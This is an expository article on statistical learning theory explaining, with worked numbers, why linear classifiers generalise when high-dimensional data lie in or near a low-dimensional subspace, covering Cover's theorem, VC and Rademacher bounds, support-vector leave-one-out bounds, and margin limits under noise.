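# Why linear classifiers generalise when high-dimensional data lie near a low-dimensional subspace

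## Why is it surprising that a linear classifier works with more dimensions than examples?

A linear classifier sorts points into two classes by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. A point x is a list of d numbers, called coordinates, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the activity of each gene in a tissue sample. The classifier has d weights, written together as w. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds the results to get the inner product w·x, then outputs the label +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The points with w·x = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin. Each side of a hyperplane is a halfspace, so linear classifiers are also called halfspaces in the literature. Many versions add a constant b, the offset, and use the sign of w·x + b, so that the hyperplane need not pass through the origin. The perceptron and logistic regression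 are familiar methods for choosing the weights.

Each method starts from n labelled training examples. Theory assumes that these examples and all future ones are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The training error of a classifier is the fraction of the n examples that it labels wrongly. Its test error is the probability that it labels a new example wrongly. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. The training error can be computed from the examples, but the test error depends on the unknown distribution, so the goal of generalisation theory is to bound the gap in advance. Such theories also use the margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point when w is scaled to length 1 and the data to length at most 1.

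When there are n examples in d dimensions, requiring w·x to equal the label, +1 or −1, on each example gives n linear equations in d unknown weights. If d is larger than n and the examples are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for any labels, even random ones. So fitting the examples gives no reason to expect w to work on new points, yet linear classifiers with far more dimensions than examples often predict well.

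Suppose we have n = 1,000 labelled greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so each image has d = 10,000 coordinates. Suppose also that the images vary mainly along k = 20 directions, so 20 numbers describe each one almost completely. The ambient dimension of the data is then 10,000 and the intrinsic dimension is 20. The training method uses all 10,000 coordinates and is not given the 20 directions in advance.

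### Covariance, spectrum and PCA

We can define "directions that matter" exactly using the covariance matrix. To compute it, we first subtract the average of all the points from each point. The entry in row i and column j of this d × d matrix is then the average product of coordinates i and j, so the diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. The eigenvectors of the matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues in descending order, λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ … ≥ λd, are called the spectrum, and their sum is the total variance.

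Principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson, keeps the first k eigenvectors and replaces each point by its projection onto them. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive it both by finding the k-dimensional flat subspace closest to the points in squared distance and by finding the k-dimensional projection that preserves the most variance. These goals are equivalent because, by Pythagoras, a centred point's squared distance from the subspace and the squared length of its projection add up to a fixed total, so minimising one maximises the other. In the example above, λ21 and every later eigenvalue would be zero if the data lay exactly in a 20-dimensional subspace, whereas data merely close to one would have a long tail of small eigenvalues. Analysts often choose k by plotting the eigenvalues and looking for an "elbow"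 where they drop, though on real images the elbow tends to be blurred.

The eigenvalues of a small sample's covariance matrix can suggest low-dimensional structure that the distribution doesn't have. A Gaussian distribution in 500 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction has no such structure. Yet for a sample of 1,000 points, the Marčenko–Pastur law, a classical result on random matrices, spreads the eigenvalues between about 0.09 and 2.9. Bandeira and colleagues point out that the large ones could easily be mistaken for a low-dimensional pattern. The distortion is worse when there are fewer points than coordinates. Any 1,000 points, once centred, have at most 999 non-zero eigenvalues, so they lie in a flat subspace of 999 dimensions, but new points from the same distribution need not lie there. A useful claim of low intrinsic dimension is therefore a claim about the distribution, and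 the intrinsic dimension k has to be well below the number of examples n.

### Cover's count of the labellings

There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points with +1 and −1. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many of these labelings a hyperplane through the origin can produce when the points are in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent. Points drawn from any distribution with a density satisfy this condition with probability one.

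The proof, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out in a page, adds the points one at a time. Write C(n, d) for the number of achievable labellings of n points in d dimensions, and add one new point. Some of the old labellings come from a hyperplane that can be made to pass exactly through the new point. Tilting that hyperplane very slightly puts the new point on either side without disturbing the others, so each of these labellings gives rise to two. Every other old labelling forces the label of the new point and gives rise to one. It remains to count the labellings that double. A hyperplane that must contain a given point has lost one degree of freedom, and projecting everything along that point leaves the same problem in d − 1 dimensions. So exactly C(n, d − 1) labellings double, and

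C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

A single point has two labellings in any dimension of at least one. Unrolling the recursion from there gives Cover's formula:

C(n, d) = 2 · [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ].

Three points in the plane have 6 achievable labellings out of 8, and four points in three dimensions have 14 out of 16. When n is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient of n − 1. These add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so C(n, d) = 2ⁿ and every labelling is achievable. When n = 2d, exactly half are. In high dimensions, the achievable fraction falls sharply around n = 2d. Orhan's Gaussian approximation implies that for d = 10,000, a hyperplane can produce almost every labelling of 19,000 points, but only about three in a trillion of the labellings of 21,000 points.

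The example has 1,000 points, far on the permissive side. If they are in general position, a linear classifier can produce all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, a number with 302 digits. Zero training error on such data is a foregone conclusion and so is no evidence that the classifier has found anything. Coin-flip labels make this vivid. Some w fits them perfectly, its test error on further coin flips is one half, and the generalisation gap is therefore one half too. Correct labels on the same 1,000 points would give the same training error of zero. Whatever separates the two cases, the training error cannot reveal it. (The premise of general position matters here: points confined to a subspace violate it, and the count then collapses.)

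### Shattering and the VC dimension

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis turned this kind of count into a bound on the gap. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible labelling of the set. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class needs to shatter only one set of that size, and the points in that set can be chosen freely.

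Halfspaces through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d. By Cover's formula, they shatter some set of d points. They cannot shatter any set of d + 1 points, because any d + 1 vectors p₁, …, p_{d+1} in d dimensions satisfy a relation a₁p₁ + … + a_{d+1}p_{d+1} = 0 in which some coefficient is not zero. If each point with a non-zero coefficient is labelled with that coefficient's sign, a w that produced these labels would make every such term aᵢ(w·pᵢ) positive, but the terms must sum to zero. With an offset b, the VC dimension is d + 1, since b acts as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

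The bound itself dates from Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. Let m(r) be the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any r points. They proved that m(r) either equals 2ʳ for every r or never exceeds rˢ + 1, where s is the smallest number of points that the class cannot shatter. A finite VC dimension thus turns exponential growth into polynomial growth. They then proved that, for n ≥ 2/ε², the probability that any classifier in the class has training and test errors more than ε apart is at most

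4 · m(2n) · exp(−ε²n/8).

The argument replaces the test error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of n points. If some classifier has a large gap between its training and test errors, then with probability at least one half its errors on the two samples also differ by a large amount. The class can label the 2n points in at most m(2n) ways, so there are at most m(2n) patterns of right and wrong answers. For each pattern, shuffling the points at random between the two halves rarely produces a large difference. Adding up these probabilities over all the patterns gives the bound.

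The exponential factor must be small enough to offset m(2n). In the example, 2,000 points are still fewer than 10,000 coordinates, so m(2n) = 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about e¹³⁸⁶, while the exponential factor is e⁻¹²⁵ even at ε = 1. With 95% confidence, the bound guarantees only that the gap is below roughly 3.3, which is uninformative because two error rates cannot differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would require about 86 million examples.

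Sharper proofs improve the formula without rescuing the example. In the form that Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, quote, the gap is at most of the order of √(VC/n), where VC stands for the VC dimension. With 10,000 and 1,000 that ratio is still 3.2 before any constant. The bound is better if some classifier in the class labels every point correctly, the case that learning theorists call realizable. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, showed that any method that returns a halfspace consistent with all its examples then reaches test error ε, with probability 1 − δ, from

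max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8·VC/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For a test error of 10% in 10,000 dimensions this comes to about 5.6 million. Even a promise that the error is below 100% takes nearly 300,000.

### Why better proofs cannot remove d

Lower bounds show that a better proof could not bring the numbers down, at least for guarantees of the same type.

Blumer and colleagues consider a uniform distribution over a set of points that the class shatters, with as many points as the class's VC dimension. For halfspaces in 10,000 dimensions, the unit vectors along the coordinate axes are such a set, because setting each weight to +1 or −1 produces any labelling, so a perfect classifier always exists. A learner that has received 1,000 examples has seen at most 1,000 of these points, which leaves at least 9,000 unseen. For every halfspace that agrees with the examples and labels an unseen point +1,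 another agrees equally well and labels it −1, so any prediction on that point is wrong for half of the possible labellings. Averaged over all labellings, the test error is at least (10,000 − 1,000)/20,000 = 0.45, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, strengthened this to a bound that grows as the required error shrinks. They put almost all the probability, 1 − 8ε, on one uninformative point and spread the remaining 8ε evenly over the other VC − 1 shattered points. With (VC − 1)/(32ε) draws, a learner can expect to hit the rare points only (VC − 1)/4 times, and it will usually have seen no more than half of them. It must guess on the rest, so its average error is at least 2ε, twice the target. Every learning method, however much computing power it has, therefore needs at least (VC −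 1)/(32ε) examples to reach error ε with 99% confidence, for any ε up to 1/8. Reaching 10% error in 10,000 dimensions takes more than 3,100 examples, three times what the example provides. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made no serious attempt to optimise the constant 32, so the true requirement may well be higher.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) states that the number of examples needed in the realizable case is at least of order (VC + log(1/δ))/ε and at most of order (VC·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, so the two bounds differ by at most a logarithmic factor.

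When no classifier in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed rises to about d/ε². In this case, called agnostic, the aim is to come within ε of the best classifier in the class. The square arises if, at the shattered points, each label is a slightly biased coin, +1 with probability ½ + ε at some points and ½ − ε at others. The best halfspace predicts the more likely label at every point. Detecting a bias of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and the learner must do this separately for most of the d points. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives the matching upper bound, of order (VC + log(1/δ))/ε², for any method that minimises the training error. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that, for every d, some class of VC dimension d still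 requires of order d/ε² examples even when each point has one fixed label, provided that the labelling rule may lie outside the class.

All these results concern the worst distribution, because the upper bounds hold for every distribution and the lower bounds are proved by constructing one distribution on which learning is hard. In the standard framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a class is learnable only if one sample size suffices for every distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes finite VC dimension as exactly the right condition for learnability in this sense. A learner with a particular data set faces only one distribution, which may be much easier than the worst one. The hard distribution above spreads the points evenly over 10,000 perpendicular directions, so the label of one point gives no information about the label of another. Images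 of real objects are unlikely to be distributed this way, so the lower bounds are no evidence that learning from the 1,000 images must fail. They do imply that any proof of success must use some fact about the images or the rule that labels them.

In the second half of their 1971 paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis replace m(r), the maximum number of labellings over all sets of r points, with an average over samples from the actual distribution. They define the entropy of a class as the average, over random samples of n points, of the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings the class can produce. Training errors converge to test errors uniformly over the class if and only if the entropy divided by n tends to zero as n grows. For 1,000 points in general position in 10,000 dimensions, this ratio has its maximum value of 1, because a linear classifier can produce every possible labelling. The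 ratio is lower for distributions whose samples allow fewer labellings, even though the VC dimension of the class is the same.

### Rademacher complexity

The measure that most current theory uses for this purpose is Rademacher complexity. Take the n sample points without their labels and toss a fair coin for each, obtaining random signs σ₁, …, σₙ. Search the class for the function f that agrees best with the signs, in the sense that the average of σᵢf(xᵢ) over the sample is as large as possible. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this best average over the coin tosses:

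R̂(F) = E_σ [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

Averaging over random samples as well gives the Rademacher complexity R(F) of the class for that distribution and sample size. For classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, R(F) equals 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest training error the class can reach on coin-flip labels, averaged over the coin flips. Abbara and colleagues use this equivalence to connect Rademacher complexity with statistical physics. The complexity is 1 for a class that can fit any labels (e = 0) and 0 for a class with only one classifier (e = ½).

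The theorem that makes this useful concerns functions with values between 0 and 1, such as the indicator of an error. As Bandeira and colleagues state it, with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class has an expected value no larger than

(its average on the sample) + 2R + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of these error functions. Passing from ±1 classifiers to their error indicators halves the complexity, so for classifiers the bound on the gap is simply R(F) plus the square root.

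The proof has three steps. First, changing one of the n examples moves the largest gap in the class by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps that gap close to its expected value. This produces the square-root term. Next, as in the 1971 argument, a second sample from the same distribution stands in for the unknown test error. Finally, an example and its counterpart in the second sample are interchangeable, so swapping them at random doesn't change the expected value. These swaps introduce the random signs, and splitting the expression into one part for each sample gives the factor 2.

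With n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the square-root term is only about 0.04, so the bound depends mainly on R(F). To guarantee a gap below 0.1, R(F) must be at most 0.06. This means the class must be so limited on data of this kind that its best member still gets about 47% of random labels wrong. A version of the theorem uses the empirical complexity R̂(F), which a researcher can in principle compute from the sample, but its square-root term is larger, at about 0.13.

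Unlike VC dimension, R̂(F) depends on the sample points. VC dimension is a maximum over all possible arrangements of points, so for halfspaces in 10,000 dimensions it is 10,000 whatever the data are. If all 1,000 sample points are identical, each halfspace must give them all one label. The best halfspace can then only match the majority of the random signs, and R̂(F) is about 0.025. For the same class and 1,000 points in general position, R̂(F) is 1. For data in a 20-dimensional subspace, it lies between these two values.

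Rademacher complexity R(F) is at most a constant times √(VC/n), so a bound based on it is never worse than the VC bound by more than a constant factor. But it reflects where the points lie and not how their true labels relate to them, because it replaces the labels with coin flips. It also covers every classifier in the class, including those that no training method would ever return. Abbara and colleagues compare the bound with exact calculations for problems in which a hidden linear rule generates the labels, and find that it does not capture the typical behaviour.

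Dependence on the data helps only if the data have some favourable structure. Abbara and colleagues prove that for halfspaces and Gaussian points with equal variance in every direction, R(F) is of order √(d/n) when n and d grow in proportion, which is the same rate as the VC bound. With 1,000 such points in 10,000 dimensions, the complexity is exactly 1 because the points are in general position with probability one.

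## What happens when the data lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace?

Suppose that every image the distribution can produce, not just the 1,000 in the sample, lies in a subspace T of dimension k = 20 through the origin. A linear classifier on these images still has 10,000 weights, but its labels depend on only 20 numbers.

### The projection argument

Split the weight vector into two perpendicular parts, w = p + u, where p is the projection of w onto T and u is perpendicular to every vector in T. For any x in T the product u·x is zero, so

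w·x = p·x + u·x = p·x.

Let z and v be the coordinates of x and p along 20 perpendicular unit vectors in T. Inner products do not depend on the choice of perpendicular axes, so w·x = v·z. Every w in 10,000 dimensions therefore labels the data exactly as some v in 20 dimensions does, and every v comes from some w, so any theorem about halfspaces in k dimensions applies to linear classifiers on data in T. For instance, the VC dimension drops from 10,000 to 20.

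The learner does not need to know T. The 20 axes appear only in the proof, and the classifier can produce the same labellings whether or not anyone has found them. A researcher who ran PCA first and trained on the 20 resulting coordinates would choose from the same classifiers.

If the flat subspace does not pass through the origin, as is usually the case for raw pixel values, it still fits inside a subspace through the origin with one more dimension. An offset b also adds one dimension, but the two together add only one, so 20 dimensions become at most 21.

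### Counting the labellings again

Cover's formula for 1,000 points in 20 dimensions gives

2 · [ (999 choose 0) + (999 choose 1) + … + (999 choose 19) ] ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁰ ≈ 2¹³³.

The last term makes up 98% of the sum. The sum is the number of labellings a linear classifier can produce when the points are in general position within T, and any other arrangement allows fewer. Without the subspace, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings were possible, so the chance that a linear classifier can fit 1,000 coin-flip labels has dropped from certainty to about one in 2⁸⁶⁷. Zero training error is now informative, because a classifier would be very unlikely to achieve it on labels unrelated to the images.

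The count also limits the Rademacher complexity, by an argument known as Massart's lemma. Suppose the class can produce N patterns of +1 and −1 on the sample. For one fixed pattern, the sum of σᵢf(xᵢ) is a sum of n coin tosses, and the expected value of exp(s · sum) is at most exp(s²n/2) for every s > 0. The exponential of the largest of the N sums is no greater than all N exponentials added together. Taking expectations and logarithms shows that the expected largest sum is at most (ln N)/s + sn/2. The best choice of s is √(2 ln N / n), which makes this √(2n ln N), and dividing by n gives

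R̂(F) ≤ √(2 ln N / n).

With N ≈ 2¹³³ the bound is 0.43. A standard simplification replaces the exact count by (en/k)ᵏ, where e ≈ 2.718, and leads to the formula that Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2015), in *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction*, give for a sample in a k-dimensional subspace:

R̂(F) ≤ √(2k ln(en/k) / n) ≈ 0.44.

The formula does not include the ambient dimension. Knowing only that 1,000 points always span at most 1,000 dimensions does not help, because k = 1,000 gives a vacuous bound of 1.41.

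Once the confidence term of 0.04 from the Rademacher theorem is added, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that a classifier with no training errors has a test error of at most 48%. That is barely better than guessing, but the bound now shrinks at a useful rate with more examples, and about 39,000 bring the guaranteed gap between training and test error below 0.1. For separable classes, the sample size that Blumer and colleagues require for a 10% test error falls in proportion to the dimension, from 5.6 million to about 11,000.

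### What training does with the invisible weights

The data cannot determine u, because adding any vector perpendicular to T to the weights leaves the output unchanged at every point of T, including all training and test points. The bounds so far hold for any u, but most common training methods give u = 0.

Methods that choose the shortest suitable weight vector w always choose one that lies in the subspace. If p is the part of w in the subspace and u is the part perpendicular to it, then |w|² = |p|² + |u|² by Pythagoras. Since p alone gives the same outputs on the data, the shortest w has u = 0. This applies to the minimum-norm least-squares solution, which is the shortest weight vector that minimises the squared error. It also applies to the maximum-margin separator, which puts the hyperplane as far as possible from the nearest training point, because that separator is equivalently the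 shortest w that satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example, where yᵢ is the label. So if the data lie in a 20-dimensional subspace of a 10,000-dimensional space, the maximum-margin separator is the same whether it is computed in the subspace or in the full space.

Gradient descent started from w = 0 also keeps w inside T. The loss on one example depends on w only through w·x, so its gradient is a multiple of x. Each step therefore adds a combination of training points to w, and w stays in their span, which lies inside T. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, use an update of this kind, in which each training point is multiplied by its label and by a number that depends on its distance from the current hyperplane. The classic perceptron rule, which adds yᵢxᵢ to w after each mistake, also keeps w in the span. So does gradient descent with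 a penalty on |w|², because the penalty only rescales w.

Warmuth and Vishwanathan quote a general result from 1997: if rotating the data does not change the predictions of a linear method, its weight vector w must be a combination of the training points. Reversing every direction perpendicular to all the training points leaves those points in place, so the method returns the same w. But because its predictions do not change when the data are transformed, the reversal must also apply to w. The part of w perpendicular to the training points therefore equals its own reverse, so it must be zero.

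Methods that treat each coordinate separately, such as a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights or the Adam optimiser, lack this symmetry and can produce weights outside the span. Gradient descent from random starting weights also ends with u ≠ 0, because no step changes the part of the starting weights outside the span. A nonzero u does not affect the output for images in T, but it does for inputs outside T.

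### The leave-one-out bound

If some hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes perfectly, the maximum-margin separator has a much better guarantee than 48%. The proof uses the leave-one-out procedure, which the 2022 paper *Hyperplane bounds for neural feature mappings* traces to Luntz and Brailovsky (1969).

Draw n + 1 examples, set one aside, train on the other n and test on the one set aside. All the examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the probability of a mistake equals the expected test error after training on n examples. It does not matter which example is set aside. Averaging over all n + 1 choices therefore gives the identity that Zhao (2012), in *Lecture Notes 15*, derives:

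expected test error after n examples = expected number of leave-one-out mistakes / (n + 1).

It remains to show that at most k of the n + 1 examples can cause a mistake. The maximum-margin w for the full set has the form

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0,

where αᵢ is positive only for examples with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 1 exactly, the ones nearest the hyperplane. These are the support vectors. Conversely, any w that satisfies all the constraints and can be written in this form is the maximum-margin solution, and that solution is unique.

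A sum of this form never needs more than k terms. If it has more, the vectors yᵢxᵢ in it are linearly dependent, because they all lie in the k-dimensional T. So some combination Σ cᵢyᵢxᵢ equals zero with at least one cᵢ positive. Subtracting a multiple of this combination from the sum leaves w unchanged. Increasing the multiple from zero until a coefficient first reaches zero removes that term. Repeating the step leaves at most k terms, all with positive coefficients.

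Now remove an example that is not among these k. The same w still satisfies the remaining constraints and still has the required form, so it is still the maximum-margin solution, and it labels the removed example correctly. Mistakes can come only from examples that appear in every possible expansion of w. Zhao calls these the essential support vectors, and there are at most k of them. Hence

expected test error ≤ k/(n + 1) = 20/1,001 ≈ 2%.

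MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* and lecture notes from the University of Oxford prove a version that uses the total number of support vectors instead of the number of essential ones. That total can exceed k if many examples tie for the smallest distance from the hyperplane.

Without the low-dimensional subspace, the same argument gives at most min(d, n + 1) essential support vectors. For the 1,000 images, this limit allows all of them, so the bound becomes 100%. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) notes that every example may in fact be a support vector in high dimensions, even when the labels contain no noise.

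The 2% is an average over possible training samples. By itself it implies only that the test error exceeds 40% for at most one sample in twenty (2% divided by 0.05). Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked in 1974 whether the maximum-margin rule also has the best possible guarantee for a single sample, and the answer came from Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*. They proved that in k dimensions the rule reaches test error ε with probability 1 − δ from a number of examples of order

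k/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ).

Their proof, like the leave-one-out argument, uses the fact that a few examples determine the classifier and deleting any of the others does not change it. The rate matches the general lower bound up to a constant factor, without the extra log(1/ε) in the upper bound for arbitrary rules that fit the examples.

### Exact error rates for evenly spread data

The typical error can be calculated, not just bounded, when the points are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and a hidden hyperplane through the origin determines their labels. Physicists calculated it using statistical mechanics, in the limit where the number of examples n and the dimension N grow in a fixed ratio α = n/N. By the projection argument, their results also apply to data with this distribution in T, with N = k. In the example, α is 50.

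On such data, a point gets the wrong label when it falls in the wedge between the hyperplanes of w and the hidden weight vector, so the test error of w is the angle between the two vectors divided by 180 degrees. For the maximum-margin rule and large α, Buhot and colleagues give an error of 0.5005/α, and Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*, obtain the more precise constant 0.500489. The rule of thumb of about 0.5·k/n is therefore correct. In the example it gives an error of 1%, or an angle of 1.8 degrees.

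The calculations cover other rules as well:

| Learning rule | Test error for large n/k | With n = 1,000 and k = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible (Bayes-optimal) | 0.4417·k/n | 0.9% |
| Maximum margin | 0.5005·k/n | 1.0% |
| A random halfspace among those that fit every example | 0.625·k/n | 1.25% |
| Least squares, with or without a penalty on the squared length of w | 0.2405·√(k/n) | 3.4% |

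Most of these constants came first from the replica method, which is powerful but not rigorous. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) proved the formulas for methods that minimise a convex loss plus a penalty on the squared length of w. In their simulations with 1,000 dimensions, the measured errors matched the theory closely, with barely visible error bars. They also found that logistic regression with the best penalty comes within about 0.00001 of the Bayes-optimal error. The formulas are exact only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, so the table's percentages for twenty dimensions are approximate. For the Bayes-optimal rule, Buhot and colleagues found in simulations that the true error in finite dimensions is slightly below the formula's value.

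Least squares is the exception because it fits w·x to +1 or −1 at every point, including points far from the boundary, where a linear function takes values of larger magnitude. With 50 examples per dimension, its error on this distribution exceeds the 2% bound that the maximum-margin rule guarantees on any separable distribution in T.

### Why 44%, 2% and 1% differ

The Rademacher bound of 44% covers every halfspace, including one chosen because it happens to do well on the sample. Chance affects the training error of poor classifiers more. With samples of 1,000, the training error of a classifier with a true error of 50% varies by about 1.6 percentage points from one sample to the next, compared with 0.3 for a classifier with a true error of 1%. The bound has to cover both, so it shrinks like √(k/n) rather than k/n. Aubin and colleagues cite a replica calculation showing that even in the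 Gaussian problem some weight vectors have a gap of order √(k/n). A better proof therefore cannot make the bound shrink faster if it must still cover all halfspaces at once.

The leave-one-out bound of 2% applies to a single rule and assumes separable classes, but otherwise allows any distribution inside T. It is nearly exact for the worst such distribution. Long and Long (2020) show in *On the Complexity of Proper Distribution-Free Learning of Linear Classifiers* that any method that returns a linear classifier has an expected error of at least about d/n on some distribution in d dimensions, which is also 2% in T.

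The 1% figure also assumes that the data are spread evenly. Under that assumption, Buhot and Gordon (1998), in *Learning properties of Support Vector Machines*, calculate that the maximum-margin rule has about 0.952·k support vectors when n/k is large, or 19 in the example. The leave-one-out bound counts all of them as mistakes, but the actual error is 0.5005·k/n, so only about half would be mislabelled if left out.

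The 2% and 1% figures apply only if a hyperplane in T can reproduce the labels. The Rademacher bound on the gap applies either way. Some kinds of label noise are less harmful than this suggests. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) replaces a fixed fraction of the training labels in the Gaussian problem with random ones. The Bayes-optimal error still falls in proportion to k/n, with a constant that depends on the fraction.

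### Why the subspace has to be flat

Data can be low-dimensional without being flat. The manifold dimension of a data set is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally, and a curve has manifold dimension 1 however it bends. Consider the curve of points (t, t², …, tᵈ), one for each number t. On it a linear classifier computes

w·x + b = b + w₁t + w₂t² + … + w_d tᵈ,

which is a polynomial of degree d with coefficients of our choice. Some polynomial of degree at most d takes any prescribed values at d + 1 distinct points, so a hyperplane can label any d + 1 points on the curve in every possible way. In the example, any 1,000 points on the curve admit all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, even though a single number describes each point.

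Placing the points on the curve does not reduce the number of possible labellings. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so if the n points are ordered by t, the possible labellings are those that switch between +1 and −1 at most d times. There are (n−1 choose j) ways to place j switches in the n − 1 gaps between neighbours, and two choices for the first label, so 2(n−1 choose j) labellings have exactly j switches. Summing over j from 0 to d gives Cover's formula for d + 1 dimensions, which is the count for points in general position when the classifier has an offset.

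Images can behave in the same way. An image with one lit pixel on a dark 100 by 100 grid can be described by two numbers, the pixel's row and column. Yet the 10,000 such images are perpendicular to one another. They are the same unit vectors for which Blumer and colleagues' lower bound gives an average error of at least 45% after 1,000 examples.

PCA can miss curved structure completely. Let t be uniform between 0 and 2π and take the curve

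(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 5000t, sin 5000t).

Its 10,000 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance ½, so its spectrum is as flat as that of pure Gaussian noise. Hyperplanes can again separate any 10,001 of its points, however they are labelled.

For a linear classifier, the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. A circle in a plane counts as two-dimensional, and all the guarantees above hold with k = 20 for a curve that twists about inside a 20-dimensional subspace. Other classifiers can benefit from low-dimensional structure that isn't flat. Gottlieb and colleagues cite earlier work showing that nearest-neighbour methods, which label a point by the labels of the closest training examples, adapt to such structure automatically. Their own bounds for such data use the doubling dimension, the base-2 logarithm of the number of half-radius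 balls needed to cover any ball in the data set. A gently bending curve can have a small doubling dimension even if no low-dimensional flat subspace contains it.

The powers of t also show how strict it is to require that data lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. If t is between −1 and 1, the high powers are tiny except near the two ends, so a few directions hold nearly all the variance. A linear classifier can still fit arbitrary labels, but only with enormous weights that amplify very small differences between points. Counting labellings does not take the size of the weights into account, so it gives the same result for this curve, which barely leaves a low-dimensional subspace, as for the second one, which spreads evenly over all 10,000 directions.

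## What happens when the data lie only near such a subspace?

Real images never lie exactly in a 20-dimensional subspace, if only because a camera's sensor adds a little noise to every pixel. Noise with a probability density over all 10,000 coordinates, however faint, puts the 1,000 images back in general position, so a linear classifier can again fit any labelling of them. The leave-one-out bound of 2% no longer applies either, because its proof requires every set of 21 examples to be linearly dependent.

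Fitting arbitrary labels then requires very large weights, as it did with the powers of t, so closeness to a subspace reduces a classifier's capacity only if something limits the size of w.

### How large the weights must be

Each training point x can be written as z + r, where z is its projection onto the nearby subspace T and r, its tail, is perpendicular to T. The residual η is the mean of |r|² over the n training points. As in the definition of the margin, the points have length at most 1. In the example η = 0.01, so if the tail is spread evenly over the 9,980 directions perpendicular to T, its standard deviation in each direction is only 0.001.

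Now try to fit coin-flip labels yᵢ using the tail alone. Suppose first that the tail parts are perpendicular to one another and all have squared length η. Then the vector

u = (y₁r₁ + … + yₙrₙ)/η

satisfies u·rᵢ = yᵢ for every example, because all the other products vanish. Its squared length is n/η, so |u| = √(n/η) ≈ 316. Dividing u by its own length gives a unit vector with an output of size √(η/n) ≈ 0.003 on every example. It labels all 1,000 points correctly, but with a margin of only 0.003.

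No other unit vector u in the tail does better. The smallest of the numbers yᵢ(u·rᵢ) is at most their average, which is the inner product of u with (1/n) Σ yᵢrᵢ and so cannot exceed the length of that vector, √(η/n). Letting the classifier also put weight on directions in T hardly helps when the labels are coin flips. The smallest number is also at most any weighted average of the numbers, and averaging weights close to 1/n can make the 20 leading coordinates cancel out of the sum. The limit then becomes about √(η/(n − k)), which is 1% higher.

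The tail parts of real noise are only nearly perpendicular. Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2012), in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, give the exact condition. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the points, so that XXᵀ holds all their inner products. Weight vectors of length at most 1 can produce every labelling with a margin of at least γ if and only if XXᵀ is invertible and

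yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y ≤ 1/γ²

for every vector y of labels +1 and −1. The left-hand side is the squared length of the shortest w whose outputs equal the labels exactly, so it generalises the n/η of the perpendicular case. For Gaussian noise spread evenly over 9,980 directions, the Marčenko–Pastur law puts the eigenvalues of the tail's inner-product matrix between about 0.47η and 1.73η. Coin-flip labels then typically allow a margin of 0.003, and even the least favourable labelling allows about 0.002.

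A linear classifier can still produce all the same labellings when the noise is smaller, but with η = 0.0001 the weights must be ten times as long and the margin falls to 0.0003.

Multiplying w by a positive number changes none of the labels it assigns, so limiting |w| has no effect unless the outputs must also have a minimum size. Suppose every training output must have the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and |w| may not exceed 30. Fitting coin-flip labels would take a w of length about 316, which is over the limit. If a direction in T separates the true labels with margin 0.1, a w of length 10 fits them. The maximum-margin rule and a penalty on |w|² both favour weight vectors that are short in this sense.

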